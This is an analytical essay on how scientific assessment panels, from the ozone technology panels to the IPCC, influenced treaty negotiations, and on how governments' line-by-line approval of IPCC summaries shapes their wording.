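Joint assessments came before agreement most clearly in this period. The Trends Panel reported a little over two years before the London decision, the 1989 reports came out the year before it, and the 1991 report came out about a year before Copenhagen. Officials also changed their proposals in ways that matched the reports. But substitutes were getting cheaper at the same time, so the atmospheric reports can't be given all the credit.

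Governments did not use everything the scientists told them. The 1989 assessment covered the warming effect of these gases, yet IISD reports that governments later let HFCs replace HCFCs without considering their effect on the climate. Governments agreed to limit HFCs only in 2016, in the Kigali Amendment. Officials seem to have read the reports with ozone in mind because that was the treaty's subject.

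### Experts from the companies that used CFCs

Edward Parson, who has written a history of the ozone negotiations, argues in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, that the panel that assessed substitutes deserves much of the credit for the rapid phase-out. He thinks most people admire the wrong reports, and most accounts of ozone science barely mention this panel.

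Earlier attempts to assess substitutes had failed. In 1979 the Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 per cent at any price, and a National Academy committee put the limit at 50 per cent. Both had asked industry for information, but companies had no reason to help a regulator discover that cuts were easy, and outsiders lacked the knowledge to prove the companies wrong.

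The panel that began work in late 1988 recruited most of its members from companies that used CFCs, such as makers of refrigerators, foams and electronics. At first it excluded the companies that produced CFCs, because negotiators distrusted them for their record of obstruction. Separate groups examined each use of CFCs and asked what could replace them and how soon. The panel often found that countries could cut further and faster than people had thought, and Parson reports that these judgements usually proved accurate or slightly too cautious. Its members then went back to their industries and taught other firms the new methods. By about 2002 the treaty's members had cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 per cent.

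Parson's explanation for why companies sent their best engineers implies that a binding agreement came first and made the good assessment possible. The 1987 treaty had already committed governments to a 50 per cent cut. In countries such as the United States, which had given up CFC spray cans, this threatened uses that were much harder to replace. Companies needed substitutes quickly, and the panel let them work on this with competitors without breaking antitrust law. Where companies thought they could still block new controls, they sent weaker people and the reports were poor.

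The panel also had protections against bias. Its organisers mixed people who wanted to sell different substitutes with people who would have to pay for them, all of whom knew enough to spot an exaggerated claim. The members wrote with little political oversight, and *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) describes the panels' advice as reaching governments "unedited and uncensored".

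Parson wrote the article to recommend the same approach for climate change, so he had a reason to emphasise how well it worked. It's also hard to separate the panel's influence from the market's, because once governments had announced a phase-out, firms would have looked for substitutes with or without a UN panel. His comparison with the failed studies of 1979 is good evidence that the panel produced better information, but weaker evidence about how many years it saved.

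The panels have continued their work since then. By 1999, the technology panel had 23 members from 17 countries, and the three panels together had produced 60 reports in a decade, according to UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology and Economic Assessment Panels* (1999). The scientific panel came to publish its assessments every four years. NOAA lists the 2022 report as the latest, and the next is due by the end of 2026.

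### The four dates

The first ozone assessment is hard to date because several documents could count as one. NOAA's *Milestones* calls the WMO's 1975 statement the first. I have used the UNEP committee's first assessment instead, because a standing group of government representatives wrote it for governments.

| | Date | Other possible dates |
|---|---|---|
| First expert warning to governments | 1974, Molina and Rowland | 1975, WMO statement |
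| First joint assessment | late 1978, UNEP committee | 1975, WMO statement; 1986, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* |
| First text in which rivals accept the danger | March 1985, Vienna Convention | March 1977, World Plan of Action |
| First binding limits | September 1987, Montreal Protocol | January 1989, when it took effect |

These dates support the first view less than ozone's reputation suggests. More than six years passed between the UNEP committee's first assessment and the Vienna Convention, so early joint science did not bring quick acceptance. Starting from *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* instead does not help the view, because rival governments had accepted the danger before that report existed. Events after Vienna support the view better. Scientists from both sides of the Atlantic agreed on how far to trust the models before governments agreed on limits, and new assessments came shortly before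 both occasions when governments tightened those limits.

Interests are a better guide than the size of the forecast ozone loss to who held out and what changed their position. The Soviet Union signed once it could finish its factories, and China and India joined once there was a fund. Governments were deadlocked when scientists forecast a loss of about 15 per cent, but agreed to cuts when the estimate was between 5 and 9 per cent. Costs explain the change between 1988 and 1990 less well. Governments had just fought hard over a 50 per cent cut, yet within three years they replaced it with a complete phase-out, after scientists had measured actual ozone losses.

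Critics of consensus can point to the Commission's five-year delay and to forecasts that proved too mild. But the forecasts were too mild mainly because the models lacked the chemistry that caused the hole, and a scientist working alone with the same models would have made the same mistake. Governments also set limits without waiting for agreement about Antarctica. The Trends Panel corrected the 1985 assessment about two years after it came out, much faster than the IPCC corrected its sea-level range.

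## Climate: why agreed wording came decades before matching action

In October 1985, seven months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention on ozone, scientists issued a warning about climate. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had pushed the ozone talks to a treaty and wanted a climate treaty to follow. Governments first created the IPCC, whose reports gave them wording on climate that nearly all of them would accept. They did not sign a climate treaty until 1992 or agree on binding limits until 1997, and those limits covered only rich countries.

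### Villach and the group of six

The warning came from a workshop at Villach, the third that the WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions (a federation of scientific bodies) had held there since 1980. The scientists attended in a personal capacity, and most came from rich countries. They agreed that in the first half of the 21st century the world could warm by more than it ever had in human history, and they urged scientists and officials to start examining policies together. (Sources differ over one important word. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, quotes the scientists as writing that this rise "would" occur, while the German environment agency's database entry, UBA's *Villach Konferenz Ereignis*, has "could".)

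In July 1986 the three sponsors set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each chose two of its six members. One member, G. Golitsyn, was Soviet. Another, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, who later became the IPCC's first chairman, recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle". It didn't have to report to any government, or even to its sponsors' governing bodies. An observer compared the members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations.

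One member got foundation money for two workshops in 1987, which proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. In June 1988, a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. These proposals were much bolder than the IPCC's later findings, but governments had no part in the group that started the process. Agrawala also thinks the workshops went beyond the science, because how much warming people should tolerate is a value judgement.

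He argues that the evidence on climate in 1985 was probably at least as strong as the evidence on ozone had been at Vienna. But a serious response would eventually mean rebuilding the energy supply of most economies, and no coalition of influential governments was asking for a climate treaty, though one had asked for an ozone treaty. If he is right, better science would not have produced a climate treaty in 1985.

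### Why the United States wanted an intergovernmental panel

Tolba wrote to George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, to urge action. American agencies disagreed about how to reply. In 1983 the National Research Council had published a cautious assessment that favoured waiting, while one from the EPA had described possible catastrophe.

According to Agrawala, the White House thought the evidence was inconclusive and expected any climate policy to be expensive, so further study suited it. The EPA and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty, but wanted governments to help settle the disputed science first. The Department of Energy objected that the Villach report was "not prepared by government officials". Agrawala suspects the department also resented the competition, since it had been writing its own assessment with many of the same scientists and had tried to promote it at Villach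 with little success. American officials also wanted to stop Tolba from controlling the climate talks as he had the ozone talks, where he had alienated US allies in Latin America.

An assessment run by governments gave the Department of Energy official experts, the White House time, and the EPA and the State Department a process that might lead to a treaty. The United States proposed an "intergovernmental mechanism", and by June 1987 the WMO's executive council had asked for one. The IPCC first met in November 1988.

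The decision to create the panel came a year before the North American heat wave and drought of 1988, so those events cannot explain it, although they are a popular explanation. They may have made the new panel more prominent, and a bibliography published by Open Philanthropy, an American funder, lists them among the causes of political interest in climate.

The American agencies also wanted control. Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, notes that an American official chaired the IPCC's working group on policy responses, and that the United States reportedly used this position to argue that its domestic efforts were working and further action was not urgent. Skodvin also suggests that the arrangement may have protected scientists in the other groups from political pressure, because governments could argue about policy in this one.

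The panel seems to have educated officials more than the White House intended. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the treaty negotiations until 1993, told Agrawala that government membership taught many bureaucrats about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. The number of non-OECD countries at IPCC plenaries rose from 14 in 1988 to 48 in 1990 and 98 in 1995. Attendance doesn't prove learning, but under the earlier group of six, officials had little idea what the scientists were doing.

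### Six findings on human influence

The IPCC's best-known sentences are about whether people are warming the planet. McSweeney (2021), in *IPCC*, sets the main statements from the panel's six assessments side by side. From 2001, the IPCC attached standard terms to its findings, each standing for a range of probability.

| Report | Finding on human influence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | people are "capable of raising" the global temperature | none given |
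| 1995 | evidence suggests "a discernible human influence on global climate" | none given |
| 2001 | greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the last 50 years | at least 66% |
| 2007 | greenhouse gases "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | at least 90% |
| 2013 | human influence is "extremely likely" the dominant cause since the mid-20th century | at least 95% |
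| 2021 | it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | stated as fact |

In 1990 IPCC scientists were certain that emissions were adding greenhouse gases to the air and that this would warm the surface. They were much less sure that it had already done so, because the past century's warming of 0.3 to 0.6°C was about the size of natural variations in climate. According to the IPCC's *Climate Change* (1992), they did not expect to detect the human effect unequivocally for "a decade or more". The 1992 update kept that judgement but gave more weight to sulphur particles from burning fuel, which cool the surface. Allowing for these particles and for ozone loss brought the models closer to the measured warming.

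For the 1995 finding, scientists compared measurements with the patterns that different causes of warming should produce, which they call fingerprints. A brighter sun should have warmed both the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere above it, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. The scientists found matches that were very unlikely to have arisen by chance. The finding still came with heavy caveats. The signal was "still emerging from the noise of natural variability", according to the text on the website of SCNAT, the Swiss academy of sciences.

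By 2001 scientists had more simulations of the whole twentieth century. Simulations that included only changes in the sun and volcanic eruptions could explain some of the warming before 1950 but not the warming after it. Some researchers also at least doubled the models' estimates of natural variability and still found a human effect (IPCC, 2007).

The 2007 assessment drew on many more models. The IPCC reported that no model combining the atmosphere and ocean had reproduced the century's warming without human causes. The models could now match the temperature record on each of six continents.

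The change in 2013 was larger than the step from 90 to 95 per cent suggests. Common Dreams' *Global Warming* (2013) points out that the 2007 finding concerned greenhouse gases alone, while the new one covered all human influences, including the particles that cool the planet. The combined human effect is smaller than the effect of the gases alone, so it is harder to show that humans caused most of the warming.

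In *Human Influence on the Climate System*, Eyring, Gillett and colleagues (2021) estimated that people had caused 1.07°C of warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019. The measured rise was 1.06°C, and natural causes such as the sun and volcanoes had contributed between −0.1 and +0.1°C. Eyring and colleagues could attribute warming since 1850–1900, instead of only since 1951, because the world had warmed further and they understood the uncertainties better.

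However, the famous 2021 sentence makes a more certain but weaker claim than the 2013 sentence. It states that people have warmed the planet, but not that they caused most of the warming. The summary by Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Change 2021*, gives the amount of warming people caused further down, as a range labelled "likely". Governments approved the 2021 sentence after Saudi Arabia, China and India had first opposed the word "unequivocal".

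Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, when the IPCC still thought that the observed warming could be largely natural. Between the 2001 and 2013 reports, the stated probability that humans had caused most of the recent warming rose from 66 to 95 per cent, while global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than a third. Doubt about the human role can therefore explain little of the delay in cutting emissions, at least in the later years.

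### What the reports contributed to the treaties

The best evidence that the IPCC influenced the 1992 climate convention is the treaty's wording. In 1990 the IPCC's scientists wrote that human activities were "substantially increasing" the concentrations of greenhouse gases, which would enhance the greenhouse effect and cause, on average, "an additional warming of the Earth's surface". The preamble to the convention that governments signed makes the same points in the same order and in nearly identical language.

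Other links between the IPCC and the climate convention are well documented. In its 1990 report, the IPCC urged governments to start negotiating as quickly as possible, and that December the UN General Assembly set up the talks. The IPCC's working group on policy had already drafted possible elements of a treaty, and Bolin spoke at every session of the negotiations. Ripert concluded that governments would "definitely not" have signed the convention without the IPCC. Few people were better placed to judge, though he may have overrated the IPCC's influence because he had chaired one of its committees.

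The report had far less effect on what governments promised to do. It calculated that carbon dioxide would stay at its 1990 concentration only if the world immediately cut emissions by more than 60 per cent. The convention asked rich countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels, but set no binding emissions limits for any country.

At a conference in Berlin in spring 1995, governments decided to negotiate new limits for rich countries, months before the IPCC approved its "discernible human influence" finding. So although they adopted the Kyoto Protocol about two years after the finding was published, their decision to negotiate came first. Tim Wirth, the chief American negotiator, did use the finding to argue that it was time to "put the science behind us" and accept binding limits.

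The finding may still have affected the American position. The papers for the next major conference, in Geneva in July 1996, included a summary of the new report (available from the UNFCCC secretariat). At that conference, Wirth announced that the United States would support binding targets. Delegates had the summary, but this doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind.

The IPCC's influence on Kyoto's accounting rules is easier to establish. The protocol requires countries to count their emissions with methods that the IPCC has accepted, and to use its conversion factors to express methane and other gases as equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide. The size of the cuts, about 5 per cent on average for rich countries, came from bargaining.

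Governments planned in advance for scientific assessment to inform the Paris Agreement of 2015. In 2010 they had adopted a goal of limiting warming to 2°C and scheduled a review of whether it was strict enough. Between 2013 and 2015, IPCC authors answered delegates' questions in a series of meetings called the structured expert dialogue. In their final report, the organisers advised governments to treat 2°C as a limit to defend, and not as a safe level of warming. In Paris, governments agreed to stay "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. Small island states had been demanding 1.5°C for years, and the dialogue strengthened their case.

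The IPCC released its synthesis report on 2 November 2014, and ten days later the American and Chinese presidents jointly announced new climate targets ahead of Paris. Despite the close dates, the report can't have started that process, because the two governments had been working on the announcement for months. They may have used earlier IPCC findings.

### The report on 1.5°C

When governments adopted the 1.5°C aim in Paris, they had little research on what it would take to achieve it. At the same conference, they invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and the emissions paths that would limit warming to that level, and the IPCC accepted in 2016. The governments' decision shaped the science by giving researchers a reason to run models for a target that many of them had neglected.

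The IPCC approved its Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C in South Korea in October 2018. It found that to stay at 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Net zero means that people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add. A net-zero date is much more useful to an energy minister than a temperature goal because it can go straight into a law or a plan.

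Britain used the report most directly. A week after its release, the British, Scottish and Welsh governments asked their official climate advisers whether to change their long-term targets because of it. In May 2019 the advisers recommended net zero by 2050, and in June the British parliament made that law, replacing the old target of an 80 per cent cut. The request, the advice and the law all refer to the same question, so we don't have to infer the report's influence from the dates.

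Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. In November 2018 the European Commission cited the report when it proposed a climate-neutral economy by 2050, but EU leaders had asked for a long-term strategy before the report appeared. China promised in 2020 to reach carbon neutrality before 2060, and India chose 2070. Both dates are later than the IPCC's global date, which is consistent with the two countries' long-standing position that rich countries should move first. But both governments may also have chosen their dates for domestic reasons and used the popular vocabulary to describe them.

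At Glasgow in 2021, nearly 200 governments adopted a joint decision that used the IPCC's figures to state what limiting warming to 1.5°C required. Carbon dioxide emissions had to fall 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero "around mid-century". In the same decision, the governments acknowledged that their existing pledges fell short of this and would leave total greenhouse gas emissions 13.7 per cent higher in 2030 than in 2010. (The 45 per cent figure covers only carbon dioxide, so the two percentages are not exactly comparable.)

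### Soviet, Russian and Chinese participation

Before the IPCC first met, countries had agreed who would lead its three working groups. Britain took the group on science, the United States took the group on policy responses, and the Soviet Union took the group on the effects of climate change, led by Yuri Izrael, a senior meteorologist. The Cold War rivals shared responsibility for the first report, but they didn't fully trust each other's work. Western scientists complained about how the Soviets managed the effects group, and the IPCC's leaders pressed the group to let a wider range of experts review its chapters.

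Russia's later behaviour fits the theory of interests better than the theory of learning. Izrael became a critic of the Kyoto Protocol while still holding a senior post in the IPCC. In 2004 the Russian Academy of Sciences told President Vladimir Putin that the protocol had no scientific basis. Russia ratified it that autumn anyway, a few months after the European Union had agreed to support Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. Russian emissions had collapsed with Soviet industry after 1990, so meeting the protocol's binding limit required almost no effort.

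Chinese scientists had a more lasting role. A scientist from China's meteorological administration co-chaired the science group for every assessment from 2001 to 2021. One of these co-chairs, Qin Dahe, was running the administration when he took the post, which is close to the arrangement Haas thought most effective. China published its first national climate programme in June 2007, four months after Qin's group finished its report.

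But Qin's influence is hard to separate from China's other reasons to act. Saving coal also reduced air pollution and dependence on imported energy. For years China set targets for carbon dioxide per unit of economic output, which let total emissions grow, and it became the world's largest emitter. Having a scientist lead an assessment evidently doesn't commit a government to defending its wording, since Chinese delegates initially opposed the word "unequivocal" when the 2021 summary came up for approval, although a Chinese scientist was co-chairing the group.

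### What the national academies added

Because governments approve the IPCC's summaries, a sceptical minister can dismiss them as politics. Statements from national academies of science avoid this problem. Seventeen academies, including those of Britain, China and India, signed a public statement supporting the IPCC's findings in May 2001. The American and Russian academies did not sign.

In June 2005, before a summit at Gleneagles in Scotland, the science academies of the G8 countries signed a joint statement with those of Brazil, China and India. The academies repeated the IPCC's judgement that most of the recent warming was likely due to human activities, and added that scientists understood climate change well enough to justify "prompt action". The IPCC's rules do not allow it to recommend policies like this. By signing, the Russian academy endorsed the mainstream finding only a year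 after advising against the Kyoto Protocol.

The statement relied on the IPCC's 2001 report and contained no new evidence. Its value was in who signed it. The president of the US National Academy of Sciences was one of the signatories, so an American official could hardly call it a foreign document. A month later, the G8 leaders, including George W. Bush and Putin, declared that they knew "enough to act now", although they set no targets. The academies had timed their statement for this summit, but it is hard to say how much they contributed, because leaders' staff negotiate summit declarations for months and the British hosts had already made climate a priority.

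### Did officials learn the words and not the lesson?

*The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, by Hai, gives some support to the objection that governments treat IPCC wording as another thing to bargain over. Using records of negotiations inside the IPCC, Hai found that states try to move its statements of scientific consensus towards their positions in the climate talks. On this reading, a government's approval of a sentence is the outcome of a negotiation, and the government may believe no more than it did before.

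Scholars of expert networks also disagree about whether the IPCC is an epistemic community. Hughes reports that Matthew Paterson saw it as one "at its most organised", while Haas doubts that his own theory of such communities applies to it, because he thinks government membership stifles the experts.

The objection is plainly wrong about the first two of the three depths of official understanding. Nearly every government has mentioned the danger and signed a treaty that attributes it to human activity. A government could have refused to sign, as China and India did at first with the Montreal Protocol.

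The objection has force at the third depth, planning and spending. The 1990 report projected that if governments did little or nothing, carbon dioxide emissions would grow from about 7 billion tonnes of carbon a year to between 12 and 15 billion by 2025. Actual emissions in 2025 were about 11.5 billion tonnes, slightly better than the forecast for inaction, and the collapse of Soviet industry accounts for some of the difference. Agrawala concluded in 1997 that the IPCC's reports did much more to keep governments concerned than to shape what they did next.

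But high emissions don't prove that governments failed to understand, because emissions also depend on whether governments are willing to pay for cuts. Barrett describes an incentive to let others pay, so a finance ministry could fully believe an IPCC report and still do little. Saudi Arabia has fought the panel's wording for decades, and an oil exporter would have little reason to do so if it thought the findings were false or unimportant.

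Adaptation is a fairer test of whether governments have understood the findings than emissions cuts are, because a country that builds higher sea walls benefits whatever other countries do. The Netherlands has planned its coastal defences around projections of sea-level rise for years, and many poorer countries have written adaptation plans but lack the money to carry them out. This suggests that governments have understood the findings better than their emissions alone would indicate, though unevenly.

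Agreed wording can also restrict a government later. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges relied partly on IPCC findings and on international decisions that the Dutch government had supported. Few countries have courts willing to go that far, but critics of any government can quote the wording it has agreed to.

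### The four dates

As with ozone, people could disagree about which climate assessment was the first joint one. The IPCC's 1990 report is the closest equivalent to the UNEP committee's ozone assessment, and Villach is the main alternative.

| | Date | Other possible dates |
|---|---|---|
| First expert warning to governments | February 1979, World Climate Conference | October 1985, Villach |
| First joint assessment | August 1990, first IPCC report | October 1985, Villach |
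| First text in which rivals accept the danger | May 1992, climate convention | November 1990, ministers' declaration in Geneva |
| First binding limits | December 1997, Kyoto Protocol, rich countries only | February 2005, when it took effect |

The convention came less than two years after the first IPCC report but almost seven years after Villach. The second gap is about the same as for ozone, where more than six years passed between the first assessment and the Vienna Convention. The short gap after the IPCC report and the borrowed wording in the preamble suggest that the panel succeeded, but when governments created it, some of them already wanted a treaty.

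The ozone and climate cases differ most in what happened after governments accepted the danger. Governments took two and a half years to agree on binding limits for ozone and five and a half for climate. The ozone limits eventually covered every country, but the United States never ratified Kyoto, which exempted China and India from its limits. As a result, the three countries that emit the most carbon dioxide have never been under a binding international limit on it.

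## Does government approval build ownership or hand out vetoes?

The IPCC's wording has ended up in treaties and court rulings partly because governments approved it themselves. They approve it by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence that every other country accepts. Supporters say this procedure makes governments part-owners of the findings, while critics say it gives a veto to whichever country has most to lose. The harm a veto does depends largely on what a delegation can block.

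### How delegates approve a summary

Governments are involved long before they debate a report's wording. Under the rules of the IPCC (2013), a scoping meeting drafts an outline, and the plenary then decides whether to prepare the report and sets its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the elected leaders of each working group choose the authors. The first draft goes to expert reviewers, normally for eight weeks, and the second goes to experts and governments for at least eight more. The IPCC later publishes the comments and the authors' replies.

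The summary alone then goes through another round, in which governments comment on a draft in writing and the authors revise it before the approval session. According to *Politics of approval*, a book chapter about the IPCC, the final draft often reaches delegations only a day or even an hour before the session opens.

At the session, the scientists who chair the working group show the text on a screen and go through it one sentence at a time. If nobody objects to a sentence, the chair brings down the gavel and moves on. If an argument goes on too long, the chair sends the sentence to a contact group, a smaller meeting where the interested delegations and some of the authors look for wording they can bring back to the plenary. Hundreds of people attend these sessions, which last several days and sometimes continue through the night.

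The authors can also refuse wording that their finished chapters don't support, because every change to the summary must be consistent with those chapters. This makes it hard for a delegation to insert a false statement, but the authors can't keep a true one that a delegation refuses to accept. Such disagreements usually end with a vaguer sentence or no sentence at all.

Once a working group has approved its summary, the full panel cannot change it. According to the IPCC fact sheet, the panel can only note any substantial disagreements and formally accept the report. Governments don't go through the chapters line by line, so their approval of the summary is a weak check on the chapters. One chapter of the 2007 assessment contained a false claim that the Himalayas would lose their glaciers within about 25 years, which was not in the summary that delegates had approved. *What Can Be Learned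 from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* lists this error among the embarrassments that led the IPCC to change its procedures.

### What approval commits a government to

Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had full ownership of the latest report because they had approved it. A negotiator who denies one of its findings has to explain why their own government agreed to it. News.at's *Weltklimarat IPCC kann seine Arbeit zunächst fortsetzen* (2026) describes approved findings as a factual basis that all governments recognise.

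Bill Hare, who runs the research organisation Climate Analytics, gives an example in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the IPCC's current troubles. During the first global stocktake, IPCC authors sat in the workshops and pushed back when countries made claims that the reports contradicted. Hare thinks this is why governments had to accept that their pledges fell far short of the 1.5°C goal. He is campaigning for the next reports to be ready for the second stocktake, so he has a reason to stress the reports' influence.

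Approval also lets scientists find out whether officials understand them. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Chris Field, an American ecologist who co-chaired the group on climate impacts for the fifth assessment, calls the procedure "a little jewel". He says it is the only place where scientists can test their explanations on governments.

However, a delegate's colleagues elsewhere in government may never hear about the sentences the delegate approved. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* reports that British members of parliament underestimated how soon global emissions had to peak. That date was in the IPCC's 2022 summary on cutting emissions, which Britain and the other member governments had approved.

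### Counting the changes

Most arguments about approval used to rest on anecdotes from participants. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of eight summaries published between 2007 and 2014. All eight grew, by 17 to 53 per cent. The average length rose from 5,572 words to 7,270 in the fourth assessment and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the fifth.

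For the 2014 summary on climate impacts, the researchers also listed every change and recorded up to two purposes for each. Of the 886 changes, the authors made 598 before the plenary, in response to written government comments, and the other 288 came during it. The earlier changes were mostly about clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Policy relevance rose from 6 per cent of the purposes before the plenary to 15 per cent during it, and emphasis and balance together rose from 12 to 17 per cent.

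The famous all-night sessions therefore accounted for only a third of the changes to this summary, but 46 per cent of its growth in length.

Mach and colleagues also measured some of the passages that governments fought over most in the fifth assessment:

| Passage | Words in draft | Words in final summary |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | 132 | 217 |
| Apparent slowdown in warming | 54 | 128 |
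| Warming from cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic damage | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions | 677 | 233 |
| Box on dangerous climate change, synthesis report | 156 | 0 |

Governments argued for a long time over all of these passages, which usually grew longer as a result. One example is the passage on cumulative emissions. Warming depends roughly on the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so any limit on warming implies a fixed budget, and countries will want to know who gets to use what is left. According to *Changing climate change*, large developing countries including China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage in 2013, and it was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. Review comments and rumours had led the authors to expect this resistance, and they wrote their chapter with it in mind. The passage survived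 and nearly doubled in length.

The exceptions came mostly from sessions where cooperation broke down. In six of the eight summaries, delegates and authors deleted between 7 and 17 words for every 100 they added. In the two most bitter cases, the 2007 summary on impacts and the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, they deleted 47 and 33. The subject alone doesn't explain what was cut. A box on dangerous climate change grew by a third in the 2014 summary on impacts, but a similar box was dropped from the synthesis report later that year. Mach and colleagues think much depends on how the scientists chairing the meeting run it.

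Word counts can't show whether a finding became weaker, because caveats and explanations both lengthen a passage. The researchers, including Field, were also judging work they had a stake in, and they chose the summary on impacts for close study because they knew it best. Someone without that stake might have counted some of the changes for "balance" as dilution.

### Madrid, 1995

In November 1995, delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid to approve the second assessment's summary of climate science. The draft stated that the balance of evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence on climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both major oil exporters, objected and wanted more tentative wording.

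Ben Santer, the American scientist who led the chapter behind this sentence, explained the evidence to a contact group. According to the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who was there, the Saudis sent nobody to the group, then objected again when its text came back to the plenary. The argument narrowed to one adjective, and by one participant's count, delegates went through 28 alternatives before Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, suggested "discernible".

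Saudi Arabia and Kuwait got the wording weakened from "appreciable" to "discernible", but they could not get the finding removed. The new word was arguably better, because "appreciable" can mean large as well as detectable, and the scientists had detected a human influence without establishing how large it was.

The chapter caused more trouble than the summary. After the meeting, Santer revised it to address government comments and match what delegates had approved. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC in the Wall Street Journal of corrupting peer review. The IPCC answered that its procedures had required the revisions. But its rules were unclear about what authors could change after a plenary, so a reader could reasonably wonder whether politicians had altered the science.

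Under the current rules, authors can change the chapters after acceptance only to match the summary, apart from minor editing. They must identify those changes in writing, so anyone can now see what they changed. The arrangement is still odd because scientists adjust the text they wrote to fit one that governments negotiated.

### Berlin, 2014

Governments removed much more from the 2014 summary on cutting emissions. The draft sorted countries into the World Bank's income groups and showed how each group's emissions had changed. Emissions had grown fastest in the upper-middle-income group, which includes China.

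UN climate talks still used a list from 1992 that separated rich countries, which had extra duties, from everyone else. Governments were about to negotiate the Paris Agreement, and several developing countries feared that an approved summary with new country groups would be used to argue for giving them new duties. Saudi Arabia, for example, counts as a developing country in the climate talks but as a high-income country at the World Bank.

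Delegates couldn't agree on any way to group countries, so the summary lost three figures and ten panels from other figures showing emissions by region or income. The passage on international cooperation shrank by two-thirds. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on cooperation, complained in an open letter that the document should be called a summary *by* policymakers.

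The figures on income groups remained available to officials in the technical summary and the chapters, but few ministers will look there. According to Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, each full volume of the fifth assessment is about 2,000 pages long, and the technical summaries are about three times as long as the summaries for policymakers.

The objecting countries had a better argument than Saudi Arabia and Kuwait did in Madrid, because there is no neutral way to sort countries. A chart of recent growth by income group draws attention to China, while a chart of all emissions since 1850 by country draws attention to the United States and Europe. Some of the report's authors later wrote that scientists should expect governments to read figures this way and should work with them on the presentation instead of trying to keep politics out.

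Rich countries also use the procedure to protect themselves. When governments approved the summary of the sixth synthesis report in 2023, Norway weakened language on cutting emissions, according to Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting*. Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. China tried to remove a sentence on how fast emissions must fall to limit warming to 1.5°C, but was willing to keep the same numbers in a chart. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* lists the United States among the large emitters that weakened the message.

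### "Welcome" or "note"

The best test of whether approval builds ownership came in 2018. At a meeting in South Korea that October, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. In December, most of them wanted the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, to "welcome" the report, but Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States (which has since left the IPCC) would agree only to "note" it. The climate talks run on consensus, as IPCC approval does, so the conference's scientific committee adopted no text on the report.

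None of the four had blocked the summary two months earlier. But the United States had put on record at the approval session that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. A government can evidently approve a text as a fair account of the literature and still refuse to be associated with it. The four may also have sent different people to the two meetings, because many countries send scientists or environment officials to the IPCC and diplomats or energy officials to the climate talks.

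The final decision in Katowice welcomed the "timely completion" of the report but not its content. The following June in Bonn, governments closed the subject by thanking the IPCC, after Saudi Arabia had drawn attention to gaps in the science.

The four countries gained very little by objecting, though their objection seems to count against the theory that approval builds ownership. Britain was already using the report to reconsider its target, and all four later adopted the Glasgow decision, which repeated the report's figures. Approval did not make the objectors use the report, but it left them in a weak position to dispute its numbers.

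### Six meetings without a timetable

In Madrid and Berlin, authors could at least check a disputed sentence against a chapter. They have no such protection when governments disagree about a report's date, because the science doesn't determine it.

The seventh assessment began in July 2023. In the six earlier cycles, governments agreed on a timetable for the main reports within 7 to 23 months, according to Carbon Brief. This time they still had no timetable after 41 months, in December 2026, having failed to agree at six sessions in a row, in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa. The scientists in charge advise publishing all three reports in 2028. Governments used to follow such advice routinely, according to Øvrebø (2026), *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp*, in the Norwegian outlet Energi og Klima.

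The date matters because of the second global stocktake. Its technical phase, in which experts examine the evidence, ends in June 2028, and ministers will draw their conclusions at a UN conference that November. During the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa, delegates produced seven possible timetables and reduced them to four, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out:

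| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

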